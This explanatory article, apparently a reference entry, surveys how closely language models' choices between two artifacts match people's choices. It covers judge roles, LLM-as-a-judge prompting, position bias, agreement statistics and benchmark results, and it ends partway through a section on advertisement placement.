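# Do language models choose the same option as people when two are compared?

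## What is being compared when a model and a person choose between two artifacts?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on examples of good answers and on preference data, in which people, and often other models, have marked the better of two answers.

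Companies and researchers now use language models to compare things as well as to write them. They show the model two artifacts, such as essays, page designs, headlines or product descriptions, and ask it to choose one. To test whether the model chooses as people do, researchers give people the same pairs, or look up what people did with them, and count how often the choices match. The result depends heavily on the question the model was asked and on which human choice it was compared with.

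Take a real pair. The American news site Upworthy used to test several headlines for one article on its visitors. In one test, 1.20% of the visitors who saw "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." clicked on it. The same article also ran under "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?", and 0.27% clicked. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, gave this pair to two models. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model, which headline had the higher click rate, and they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which headline it would click as a reader. Both picked the Batman headline, which lost. (Jung and An chose the example by a rule that required both models to be wrong, so it is no guide to how often models err.)

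### Four roles

The two models in this example answered different questions, and there are at least two more that one could ask about the same headlines.

An editor who asks which headline is better wants the chooser's own judgement. The chooser is then an *evaluator*, and may well mark down the superhero headline for hiding who the superhero is. A marketing manager who asks which headline will draw more clicks wants a forecast about other people. The chooser is then a *predictor*, and can pick the superhero headline while thinking it is worse written. A researcher with no readers at hand may instead tell the model to answer as a reader, perhaps one of a given age and political leaning. The model is then a *proxy* for that reader, and the researcher assumes that it chooses as the reader would.

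The *presenter* must guess the audience's taste, as a predictor would, but also has a reputation to protect. Suppose a freelance writer has drafted both headlines and can send a client only one. A headline that draws clicks may still make the writer look tacky. People are not always good at choosing what to present. Psychologists studying the presenter's paradox found that presenters add a minor extra that lowers the audience's opinion of the whole.

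A person can give different answers in these roles without contradicting themselves. A model that agrees with people as an evaluator may therefore disagree with them as a presenter, so someone who wants to use it as a presenter needs evidence from that role.

### Does the role change a model's answer?

Asking a model to predict which option people chose, rather than to choose for itself, can greatly change how well its answers match people's choices. Jung and An asked the same models which headline in each of 2,292 pairs got more clicks, and also which one they would click. They scored both answers against the recorded clicks, giving half a point when a model changed its pick after they reversed the order of the headlines. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68.0% as a predictor and 65.5% as a reader. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, fell from 61.4% to 51.1%, which is close to chance. Testing Haiku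 only as a predictor would therefore have greatly overstated its accuracy as a simulated reader.

Research on opinion surveys has run into the same gap. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separate emulation, where a model answers many times as an individual respondent, from estimation, where it states directly what share of people would give each answer. They used 59 questions from a Pew survey on economic matters and compared "base" models, which have only had pretraining, with versions that had the later training too. Their error measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers one would have to move between options to turn the model's distribution into the human one. For the largest model they tested, Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, the later training cut the average estimation error from 0.223 to 0.185. It also raised the emulation error from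 0.274 to 0.427, and spreading the answers evenly over the four options would have given 0.271. So the trained model described the public fairly well and imitated its members worse than a uniform guess. (In the smallest pair of models the later training brought no clear gain in estimation.)

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they simulate them. Newer models still show this gap. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), which covers simulated social experiments, GLM-5.3 scored 0.847 when it had to judge a known human effect and 0.453 when it had to reproduce it by playing the participants. Every other model tested also scored higher at judging. These studies use surveys and experiments rather than pairs of artifacts, but they are directly relevant to the difference between a predictor and a proxy.

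Smaller changes to the question can also change the answer. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. The models most often answered Nike when told to name a running shoe brand and Brooks when asked to recommend one. When Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, the most common brand differed from the most common answer to the naming question in 26 of the 42 categories. The models had to come up with the brands themselves, so this is indirect evidence about choices between two given options.

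Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, used fixed pairs of baby names, invented city names and numbers. They asked for a preference in 50 near-identical wordings, and which features won varied with the wording more than chance would explain. One cause is easy to see, because when asked which name it "would put first", the model mostly gave the one that comes first in the alphabet. Blumer and colleagues found no reason for the effects of many other wordings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a model compared countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and changing the setting moved its preferences far more than paraphrasing the instructions did.

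### What is an LLM judge?

An *LLM judge* is a language model that evaluates artifacts in place of a human rater. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the prompt usually contains the original request, one or more candidate answers, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge may score a single answer, pick the better of two, or rank a longer list. A *reward model* does a related job, but developers train it to output a number, and its criteria come from its training data. Anyone can change an LLM judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt.

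The practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of an idea that others were also trying at the time. Standard tests then mostly used questions with short, checkable answers, and their scores did not distinguish the chat assistants that people liked from the raw models that they did not. Zheng and colleagues therefore collected human votes in two ways. For MT-Bench, they wrote 80 two-part questions, on subjects from travel writing to algebra, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared the answers of six models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two anonymous models, voted for the better response and only then learned the models' names. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

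Votes like these are slow and expensive to collect, so the team tried using GPT-4 in place of the voters and reported that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. LLM judging spread quickly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe it as the dominant way to evaluate language models, with hundreds of documented uses in companies' working systems. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes another use, learning from AI feedback, in which a judge's choices become training data. This is already routine. Parikh notes that an LLM judged half of the preference pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3, and that GPT-4o rated the answers used to train another, Tulu 3.

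### How a pairwise prompt works

In a *pairwise comparison* the judge sees two artifacts and picks one, sometimes with a tie allowed. In their default prompt, for example, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers and consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tell it not to let the order, the length or the assistants' names affect the result. The model has to write a short explanation first and then give its verdict as A, B or C (for a tie) inside double square brackets, so that a program can extract the letter. The user's question and the two answers, labelled A and B, come at the end of the prompt.

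One prompt in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test for judges, asks only for the preferred response, without an explanation. Another has the model write its own answer before it looks at the two candidates. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ask the model which of two answers it is more confident is correct, "1 or 2", and allow no tie. Strictly speaking, this is a narrower question than which answer is better.

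A model's verdict can also depend on the order in which the artifacts are shown. In one case from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two lists of tips on business etiquette in Japan. It preferred whichever list came first and each time explained that this list was more detailed, even though the prompt warned it about order. Researchers therefore often run an *order swap*, in which they show the pair a second time with the positions exchanged. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

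With an open model, researchers can also ignore the written letter and read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible letters. In Jung and An's test, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the question about clicks from 56.5% to 59.2%, so the same model with the same prompt can have different accuracies depending on how its choice is read.

### Why pairs instead of scores?

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces pairwise comparison to the psychologist Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. Machine translation researchers later ranked systems by asking people which of two translations they preferred.

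For language models, the practical argument for comparing answers rather than scoring them is mostly about ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge could score each answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. When it saw two answers side by side, it almost always chose a winner, even though it could still call a tie. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the stronger of two judges ranked descriptions of a simulated lander more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because it often repeated the same extreme scores, giving 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9. Zheng and colleagues add that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

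The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of artifacts, and 100 artifacts make 4,950 pairs. To reduce the work, researchers usually compare only some of the pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each artifact a strength. If two artifacts have strengths *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)), so an artifact whose strength is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. On two of their benchmarks, Remeli and Hardt collected only 20 to 30% of the possible pairs and still got rankings as good as those from complete sets.

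The advantage of side-by-side comparison may not be general. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* cites work in which side-by-side prompts made a judge's biases stronger. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's separate scores, once converted into choices, matched people's choices about as well as its direct comparisons did, although they produced more ties. A choice also gives less information than a good score would, because it doesn't show whether the winner is excellent or only the less bad of two failures.

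### What counts as the human choice?

Scoring a model's choice requires a *reference label*, the answer that counts as right for that pair. Studies use three kinds, and a high score against one does not imply a high score against the others.

*Stated preference* is what people say they prefer when asked. The votes in MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are stated preferences. They are suitable to compare with the choices of a model acting as an evaluator, because the voters were evaluators too.

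*Revealed preference* is the preference people show through their behaviour. The standard example is the archive of Upworthy headline tests. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes 32,487 tests from 2013 to 2015, in which the site randomly assigned visitors to headlines and recorded how often each headline appeared and how many clicks it drew. Because assignment was random, a clear difference in clicks comes from the headline and not from a difference in audience. Clicks can still differ from opinions, since readers may click on click-bait they dislike.

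Click labels also come from visitors who each saw only one version of the headline, so nobody compared the two. In the superhero test, roughly 99 in 100 visitors didn't click, and the "winner" is the headline that a slightly larger share of its visitors clicked. The label describes the behavior of a crowd, which is what a predictor needs, but it is a weak guide to what any one reader would pick, which a proxy has to get right.

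The third kind, *objective correctness*, is not a preference. An answer to a sum is right or wrong whatever people think of it. Zheng and colleagues give a case in which one answer put a bookshop bill at $115 and the other at $295. GPT-4 judged the second correct, with the working written out. The true total is $280, which GPT-4 found when asked to solve the problem alone. A rater who only wanted the closer answer might also have chosen $295, but both answers are wrong when judged for correctness.

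Judges that do well on one kind of label can do badly on another. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and on JudgeBench, where the labels are based on correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Part of these changes in rank is noise, because the MT-Bench scores are so close that a small difference moves a judge several places.

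The two standards sometimes rank models similarly, even when many of the individual choices rest on something other than correctness. Remeli and Hardt had a judge compare models' answers without seeing the solutions. On four of five benchmarks, the resulting ranking was close to the ranking by accuracy, with only 6 to 9% of model pairs ordered differently. But in almost 60% of the individual comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not have decided them.

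None of these labels quite fits the presenter. For the freelance writer choosing between two headlines, the matching record would be what other writers chose to send, or what the client thought of them afterwards. Votes for the better answer and click counts don't include either.

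## How is agreement between a model's choices and people's choices measured?

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of pairs on which the model's choice matches the reference label. If a model and a person compare the same 100 pairs of headlines and pick the same headline in 74 of them, raw agreement is 74%.

When several people have rated each pair, researchers must also decide whose choice to compare with the model's. Zheng and colleagues use the choice of one randomly selected person. If three people choose A, A and B, a model that chooses A scores two-thirds on that pair. It would score 1 if compared with the majority choice, so percentages from studies that use different methods aren't directly comparable.

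### What happens to ties?

A researcher can treat a tie as a third possible answer, drop the pair, or give half a point. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes when ties counted as an answer, and on 85% when ties were dropped. Pairs also counted as ties if GPT-4 chose differently when the order of the options was swapped. Random guessing would give 33% agreement with ties and 50% without them. The 85% figure covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes, and the two percentages together imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed on about a third of the rest.

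The rule for handling split votes can also change the reference labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers rated each of 10,461 pairs of model answers. The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs. When Jha recorded split votes as ties, the expert and crowdworker labels had opposite winners on 2.5% of pairs. When answer A won if either rater in a group had picked it, the figure was 29.8%.

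A tie may mean that two answers are equally good, that the judge is unsure, or that the judge has missed a difference that people can see. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but one left out a step of the evidence and included impressive-looking citations. Both human annotators preferred the more complete answer in 91 pairs. Stricter instructions to ignore citations stopped the judges from rewarding them, but also led the judges to call some of these pairs ties. A score that excludes ties would not show that the judges had missed these differences.

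### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who guess will still agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own proportions of A and B choices but assigned them to pairs at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

The same 74 agreements on 100 pairs can give different values of kappa. If the model and the person each chose A 50 times, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.24 / 0.50 = 0.48. If each chose A 80 times, p_e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.06 / 0.32 = 0.19. The lower kappa reflects weak agreement on B. The person chose B on 20 pairs, and the model also chose B on just 7 of those. Choosing B at random on 20 of the 100 pairs would have matched 4 on average.

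But kappa is also less stable when the labels are skewed. Four more agreements would raise it from 0.48 to 0.56 in the balanced case and from 0.19 to 0.31 in the skewed one. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes an extreme case called the kappa paradox. When nearly every label is the same, expected agreement approaches observed agreement, and kappa can be negative even though the raters agree on most items.

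Zhao and colleagues therefore report two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For two options, PABAK is 2p_o − 1, which ignores the skew. AC1 assumes less chance agreement when one label is much more common. In the skewed example, the same 74 agreements give a kappa of 0.19, a PABAK of 0.48 and an AC1 of 0.62, so a corrected score is hard to interpret unless the study names the correction.

In pairwise comparisons, researchers can often prevent the skew by shuffling the answers, because A and B are only positions. The usual software for RewardBench, another test for judges, always puts the answer that people preferred in position A, so p_e equals p_o and kappa is 0 for every judge. Norman and colleagues shuffled the positions and got kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

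They also warn that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Much of the gap probably comes from how ties are counted. With three possible answers and a chance rate of one in three, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, so chance can't explain most of the gap. Their 85% leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while their kappa appears to include them. The 66% from 2023, which does include ties, gives a kappa of 0.49 at the same chance rate.

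### More raters and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who choose among unordered categories. *Krippendorff's alpha* also works with more raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. It equals 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

On a scale from 1 ("A is much better") to 5 ("B is much better"), alpha can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. One common version squares the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2. Skewed labels can lower both alpha and kappa, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also gives the raw percentages.

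Raw and corrected figures can leave quite different impressions. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), by Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, LLM judges agreed with one another 78% of the time and with people 89% of the time. The matching kappas were 0.39 and 0.78, so 11 points of raw agreement went with a doubling of kappa. (The human check covered only 32 comparisons, which the team had picked partly because the LLM judges agreed on them, so it doesn't show that models agree better with people than with each other.)

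### Order swaps

When a model compares texts X and Y twice, with their order swapped the second time, and must choose a winner each time, there are four possible outcomes.

| Choice when X comes first | Choice when Y comes first | What the choice followed |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | content (X preferred) |
| Y | Y | content (Y preferred) |
| X | Y | position (first both times) |
| Y | X | position (second both times) |

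*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls the third outcome primacy and the fourth recency. Together they made up 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. If the judge may also answer "equal", it can give that answer both times, which is consistent, or only once. *LLMAdBench* (2026) counts a single "equal" answer as an error, whereas Zarei and colleagues report it separately from a full reversal.

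A judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict on about half the pairs when the order was swapped, so a reversal alone does not prove position bias. To separate random reversals from position bias, researchers can repeat the question without changing the order. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) did this with models that judge edited images. Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after a swap but on only 10.5% after an identical repeat, so most of its reversals came from the order.

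When a judge reverses its choice after the two options are swapped, researchers can count the pair as a tie, give half a point, or keep the verdict in which the judge was more confident, as Itzhak and colleagues do. They can also drop such pairs, which removes inconsistent choices but leaves fewer pairs. The remaining pairs are no longer typical if the judge reverses mostly on close pairs.

### How position bias hides a preference

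Showing every pair in both orders stops either text from gaining an advantage, but the average can still hide a preference. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, give an example. Suppose a model takes whichever text comes first 80% of the time, regardless of content. In the other 20% of cases, it picks text written by a language model over text written by a person 90% of the time. Each kind of text comes first equally often, so the choices based on position split evenly. The model-written text then wins

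0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.58

of the time, which looks like a mild preference.

Sorting the pairs into the four outcomes makes the preference visible again. If the two showings are independent, the model picks the same text twice on about 19% of pairs, and on 91% of those it picks the model-written one. A seller who wants to know how often this model, as the shopper, will choose model-written copy shown in random order needs the 58% figure. The 91% figure describes what the model favours when content determines its choice, but it is based on about a fifth of the pairs.

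Position bias lowers agreement with people in the same way. A model that takes the first text 80% of the time and otherwise always makes the human choice would have a raw agreement of only 60%.

### From choices to rankings

Many users of LLM judges care more about which chatbot or page template wins overall than about single pairs. The simplest summary is a *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that a system wins, usually with ties counted as half. A system can get a high win rate by facing weak opponents. Bradley-Terry scores take the opponents into account, because all the systems' strengths are fitted together to make the observed wins and losses as probable as possible. Leaderboards often convert these strengths to the chess Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A strength gap of 1 is about 174 Elo points.

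A Bradley-Terry model uses one number per system to predict every match. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests whether that is enough by fitting an extra multiplier for pairs of related models. For models that differed only in size, the multiplier was 1.47 with ties dropped and 1.32 with ties counted as half a win. But the uncertainty range for the first figure was 0.83 to 2.37, so this dataset doesn't rule out the plain Bradley-Terry formula, which is equivalent to a multiplier of 1.

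*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same systems, such as one from a model's choices and one from people's. It takes the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. If two rankings of four systems differ only by one swap of neighbours, they agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

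Two raters who compare three systems' answers to ten questions can disagree on many pairs of answers and still rank the systems in the same order.

| Match | Rater 1: the second system wins on | Rater 2: the second system wins on | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | questions 1–3 | questions 4–6 | 6 of 10 |
| Q against R | questions 1–3 | questions 4–6 | 6 of 10 |
| P against R | questions 1–2 | questions 3–4 | 4 of 10 |

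The raters disagree on 16 of 30 comparisons, slightly more than the average of 15 expected from coin flips. Yet both raters' choices give P a win rate of 75%, Q 50% and R 25%, so their rankings match and tau is 1.

Jha found a milder version of this in real data. Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. Both groups still ranked the six models identically, but this was partly luck. Jha estimates a 28% chance that switching groups would have changed the ranking, rising to 86% with ten models spread over the same range of win rates.

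The accuracy of a ranking built from a model's choices also depends on which pairs the model and people disagree on. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that all matched people on 60% of pairs. Judges whose errors fell on pairs of very unequal quality produced much worse rankings than judges whose errors were spread evenly. Brocai and Becker then had real models compare school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. When the order of the two texts was swapped, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, chose the same text on only 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Whenever Gemma's choice changed, it had picked the first text both times, so those pairs counted as ties, and the few remaining choices were enough to put the texts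 roughly in order.

Jha's data fit this account less well, because the experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close. This may be because Jha measured the gap in quality between models, while Brocai and Becker measured the gap between individual texts. A weak model sometimes writes an answer as good as a strong model's.

### Distances between distributions

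If 60 of 100 people prefer A, a model that always chooses A agrees with a random person 60% of the time. A model that chooses A in 60% of repeated runs agrees with a random person only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The first model has higher agreement, but the total variation distance between its choices and the public's is 0.4, compared with 0 for the second. A researcher who wants a proxy for a varied audience should therefore report a distance as well as agreement. Another option is *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is also 0 when they are identical.

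### Choices that go in circles

A ranking makes sense only if the choices behind it are mostly *transitive*, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its choices form a cycle.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare the answers of three models at a time, with every pair shown in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21 to 23% regardless of how close the models were. Position bias explains part of this, as it affected at least one comparison on more than 96% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where order made no difference.

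The cycles disappeared when the win rates of 20 models were averaged over all the instructions, but the averages were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, drew with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

Small mismatches like this are a problem for leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as that opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank every time. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised Kendall's tau with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena from 0.82 to 0.86. This means the number of model pairs ordered differently from the human ranking fell from 17 to 13 out of 190.

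Other studies count differently. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of triples, but they counted only triples in which the judge picked the same winner in both orders of presentation for all three pairs, which left as few as 117 of 800. Brocai and Becker found no full cycles. Most of their non-transitive cases were triples in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. This can be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

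Human reference labels can form cycles too, even if each person is consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three options P, Q, R; a second ranks them Q, R, P; and a third ranks them R, P, Q. The group prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, each by two votes to one. A model with consistent preferences can match at most two of these three labels.

### Reliability and validity

*Test-retest reliability* is the extent to which a judge gives the same verdicts when it is given the same prompts again. *Validity* here is the extent to which those verdicts measure what people would choose. A judge that always picks the first text has perfect test-retest reliability, but if the order of the texts is random, it agrees with people half of the time and has a kappa of 0.

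A model can be highly repeatable and still favor one position. Among the models that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest score, 0.992, yet it chose the option in one of the two positions 69% of the time.

A model can choose consistently and still disagree with people. One that always picks the longer text will make the same choice when the order of the two texts is swapped, and it will never pick A over B, B over C and C over A, whichever texts people prefer. When Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to GPT-4's prompt, its consistency under swaps rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same. Agreement between several LLM judges doesn't show that they agree with people either, since they may all favor long answers.

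A retest also measures consistency only under the exact conditions it repeats. Jha changed only a judge's required answer format, keeping its prompt and settings fixed. The judge gave the same verdict as before on just 47.2% of 500 pairs.

Low reliability limits agreement, because a judge that changes its verdict on a pair can't match a fixed label both times. High reliability removes that limit, but it isn't evidence that people would choose the same option as the judge.

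## How often do LLM judges pick what people pick?

When a person prefers one of two chatbot answers, a good LLM judge picks the same one about 85% of the time. When one answer is provably correct, the best judges pick it on more than 95% of pairs. On dietary and mental health advice, one judge matched professionals on only 60 to 68% of pairs. On creative writing, judges do little better than chance.

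### The 2023 figures

The 85% figure comes from Zheng and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with human raters on MT-Bench, where each question has two parts. On the first part, GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 85% of votes without ties and 66% with ties, while two raters agreed with each other on 81% and 63%. On the second part, GPT-4's figures were the same and the raters' were slightly higher, at 82% and 67%. On a sample of about 3,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people on 87% without ties and 64% with ties.

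A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because any single rater is sometimes in the minority. If nine in ten people prefer answer A, a model that picks A matches 90% of them, whereas two randomly chosen people match only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. GPT-4's higher agreement rate therefore doesn't mean that it judged better than the raters did.

The same arithmetic limits how well any judge can do. Suppose two people agree on 81% of pairs. A judge that always sides with the majority would match a random person on 89% of pairs if people disagree a little on every pair, and on only 81% if they split evenly on some pairs and agree completely on the rest. GPT-4 was already inside this range in 2023. (This is only a rough guide, because the figures for GPT-4 and for the raters cover different sets of votes.)

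When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the team showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

Leaving out ties makes weaker judges look better than they are. On the Chatbot Arena votes without ties, GPT-3.5 matched people 83% of the time and an early version of Claude 84%, not far below GPT-4. With ties counted, they fell to 54% and 53%, about ten points below GPT-4. The weaker judges more often changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, and Zheng and colleagues recorded this as a tie. So the percentages without ties are based on about 1,500 votes for each of the weaker judges and 1,944 for GPT-4.

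Agreement also depends on how evenly matched the answers are. On MT-Bench, it rose from 70% when two models had similar win rates to nearly 100% when their win rates were very different. The test included very unequal pairs, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a model that had only been pretrained. For two good drafts, agreement is likely to be closer to 70% than to 85%.

Researchers still use these numbers for quite different tasks. *MindTailor* (2026), which describes an emotional support system, uses the 63% and 81% as a reference point for the reliability of its own LLM judges. But those figures measure how often raters, mostly graduate students, agreed about the chatbots of 2023. People may agree more or less often about which message would comfort someone.

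### Have newer judges improved?

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges, released between April 2024 and March 2026, on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. The table shows results for six of the judges and the range for all 21, with raw agreement first and Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench (human preference) | JudgeBench (correctness) | RewardBench (chosen or rejected answer) |
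|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% (0.45) | 66.7% (0.31) | 88.3% (0.75) |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% (0.45) | 75.1% (0.49) | 90.6% (0.81) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% (0.46) | 81.2% (0.61) | 94.0% (0.88) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (0.47) | 66.4% (0.28) | 89.2% (0.77) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (0.49) | 95.6% (0.88) | 94.3% (0.88) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (0.51) | 96.4% (0.84) | 95.6% (0.90) |
| All 21 judges | 78.8–85.1% (0.38–0.51) | 64.5–96.4% (0.27–0.88) | 82.9–95.6% (0.62–0.90) |

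On MT-Bench, the best judge in Norman and colleagues' study matched people on 85.1% of pairs, barely more than GPT-4's 85% three years earlier, in 2023. Norman and colleagues used a slightly stricter rule, however. They counted an error when the person had a preference and the judge called a tie, whereas the 2023 study dropped those pairs.

The MT-Bench kappas look low next to the percentages partly because they appear to include the pairs that people called ties. If chance agreement is one in three, these kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 58 to 67% with ties counted. GPT-4's 66% from 2023 would be near the top of that range.

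On JudgeBench, kappa rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4, while on MT-Bench it rose only from 0.451 to 0.457. The JudgeBench scores may understate what the newer models can do, because Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the long reasoning that many of these models normally write before they answer.

Eleven of the 21 judges moved four or more places in the rankings from one test to another, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every test. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but got a third of the JudgeBench pairs wrong, while random guessing would get half wrong.

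Models released since then still often disagree with people on harder tasks. In *DSArena* (2026), where people compared AI agents' work on data science tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each matched 66 to 67% of 500 human votes.

### Advice from dietitians and psychologists

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) covers two fields where raters need professional training to tell a good answer from a bad one, which is rarely the case on general tests. The team wrote 25 requests for dietary advice and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer in their own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

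GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement to 68% with the dietitians and 64% with the psychologists. This is weak evidence that the instruction helps, because agreeing on one more pair out of 25 would add four points.

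The study also covered narrower judgments, such as which answer was clearer or more accurate. Agreement on these ranged from 40% to 80%, but each figure is based on only about ten questions. For example, the expert instruction cut agreement with the psychologists on clarity from 70% to 40%, a difference of about three questions.

In a written explanation, one psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems, and its explanations mostly repeated details from the answers or the request. It also tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the professionals worried that too much information would confuse or alarm a client. GPT-4 wrote its explanations after choosing, so they may not show what led to the choice.

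Szymanski and colleagues then gave the same pairs to people without professional training, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. On news summaries, however, Narayanan (2026) found in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that a judge's scores followed experts' scores and were almost unrelated to crowdworkers' scores.

Agreement can be higher on a specialised task. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to talk with people as caregivers, reports that preferences based on an LLM judge's scores matched the majority of three human votes on 81.3% of 400 pairs, counting ties. Kappa was 0.64. Comparing the judge with a majority vote raises the figure, and the team had an interest in high agreement because its main evaluation relies on this judge.

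### Where should an advertisement go?

In *LLMAdBench*, the two options in each pair are almost identical. The test takes 258 real chatbot conversations and makes four versions of each answer by placing one matching advertisement before it, early in it, late in it or after it. The answer itself stays the same, and the advertisement's wording changes only slightly to fit its surroundings. Comparing the four versions two at a time gives six pairs per conversation. Annotators saw each pair in two forms, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once unmarked.

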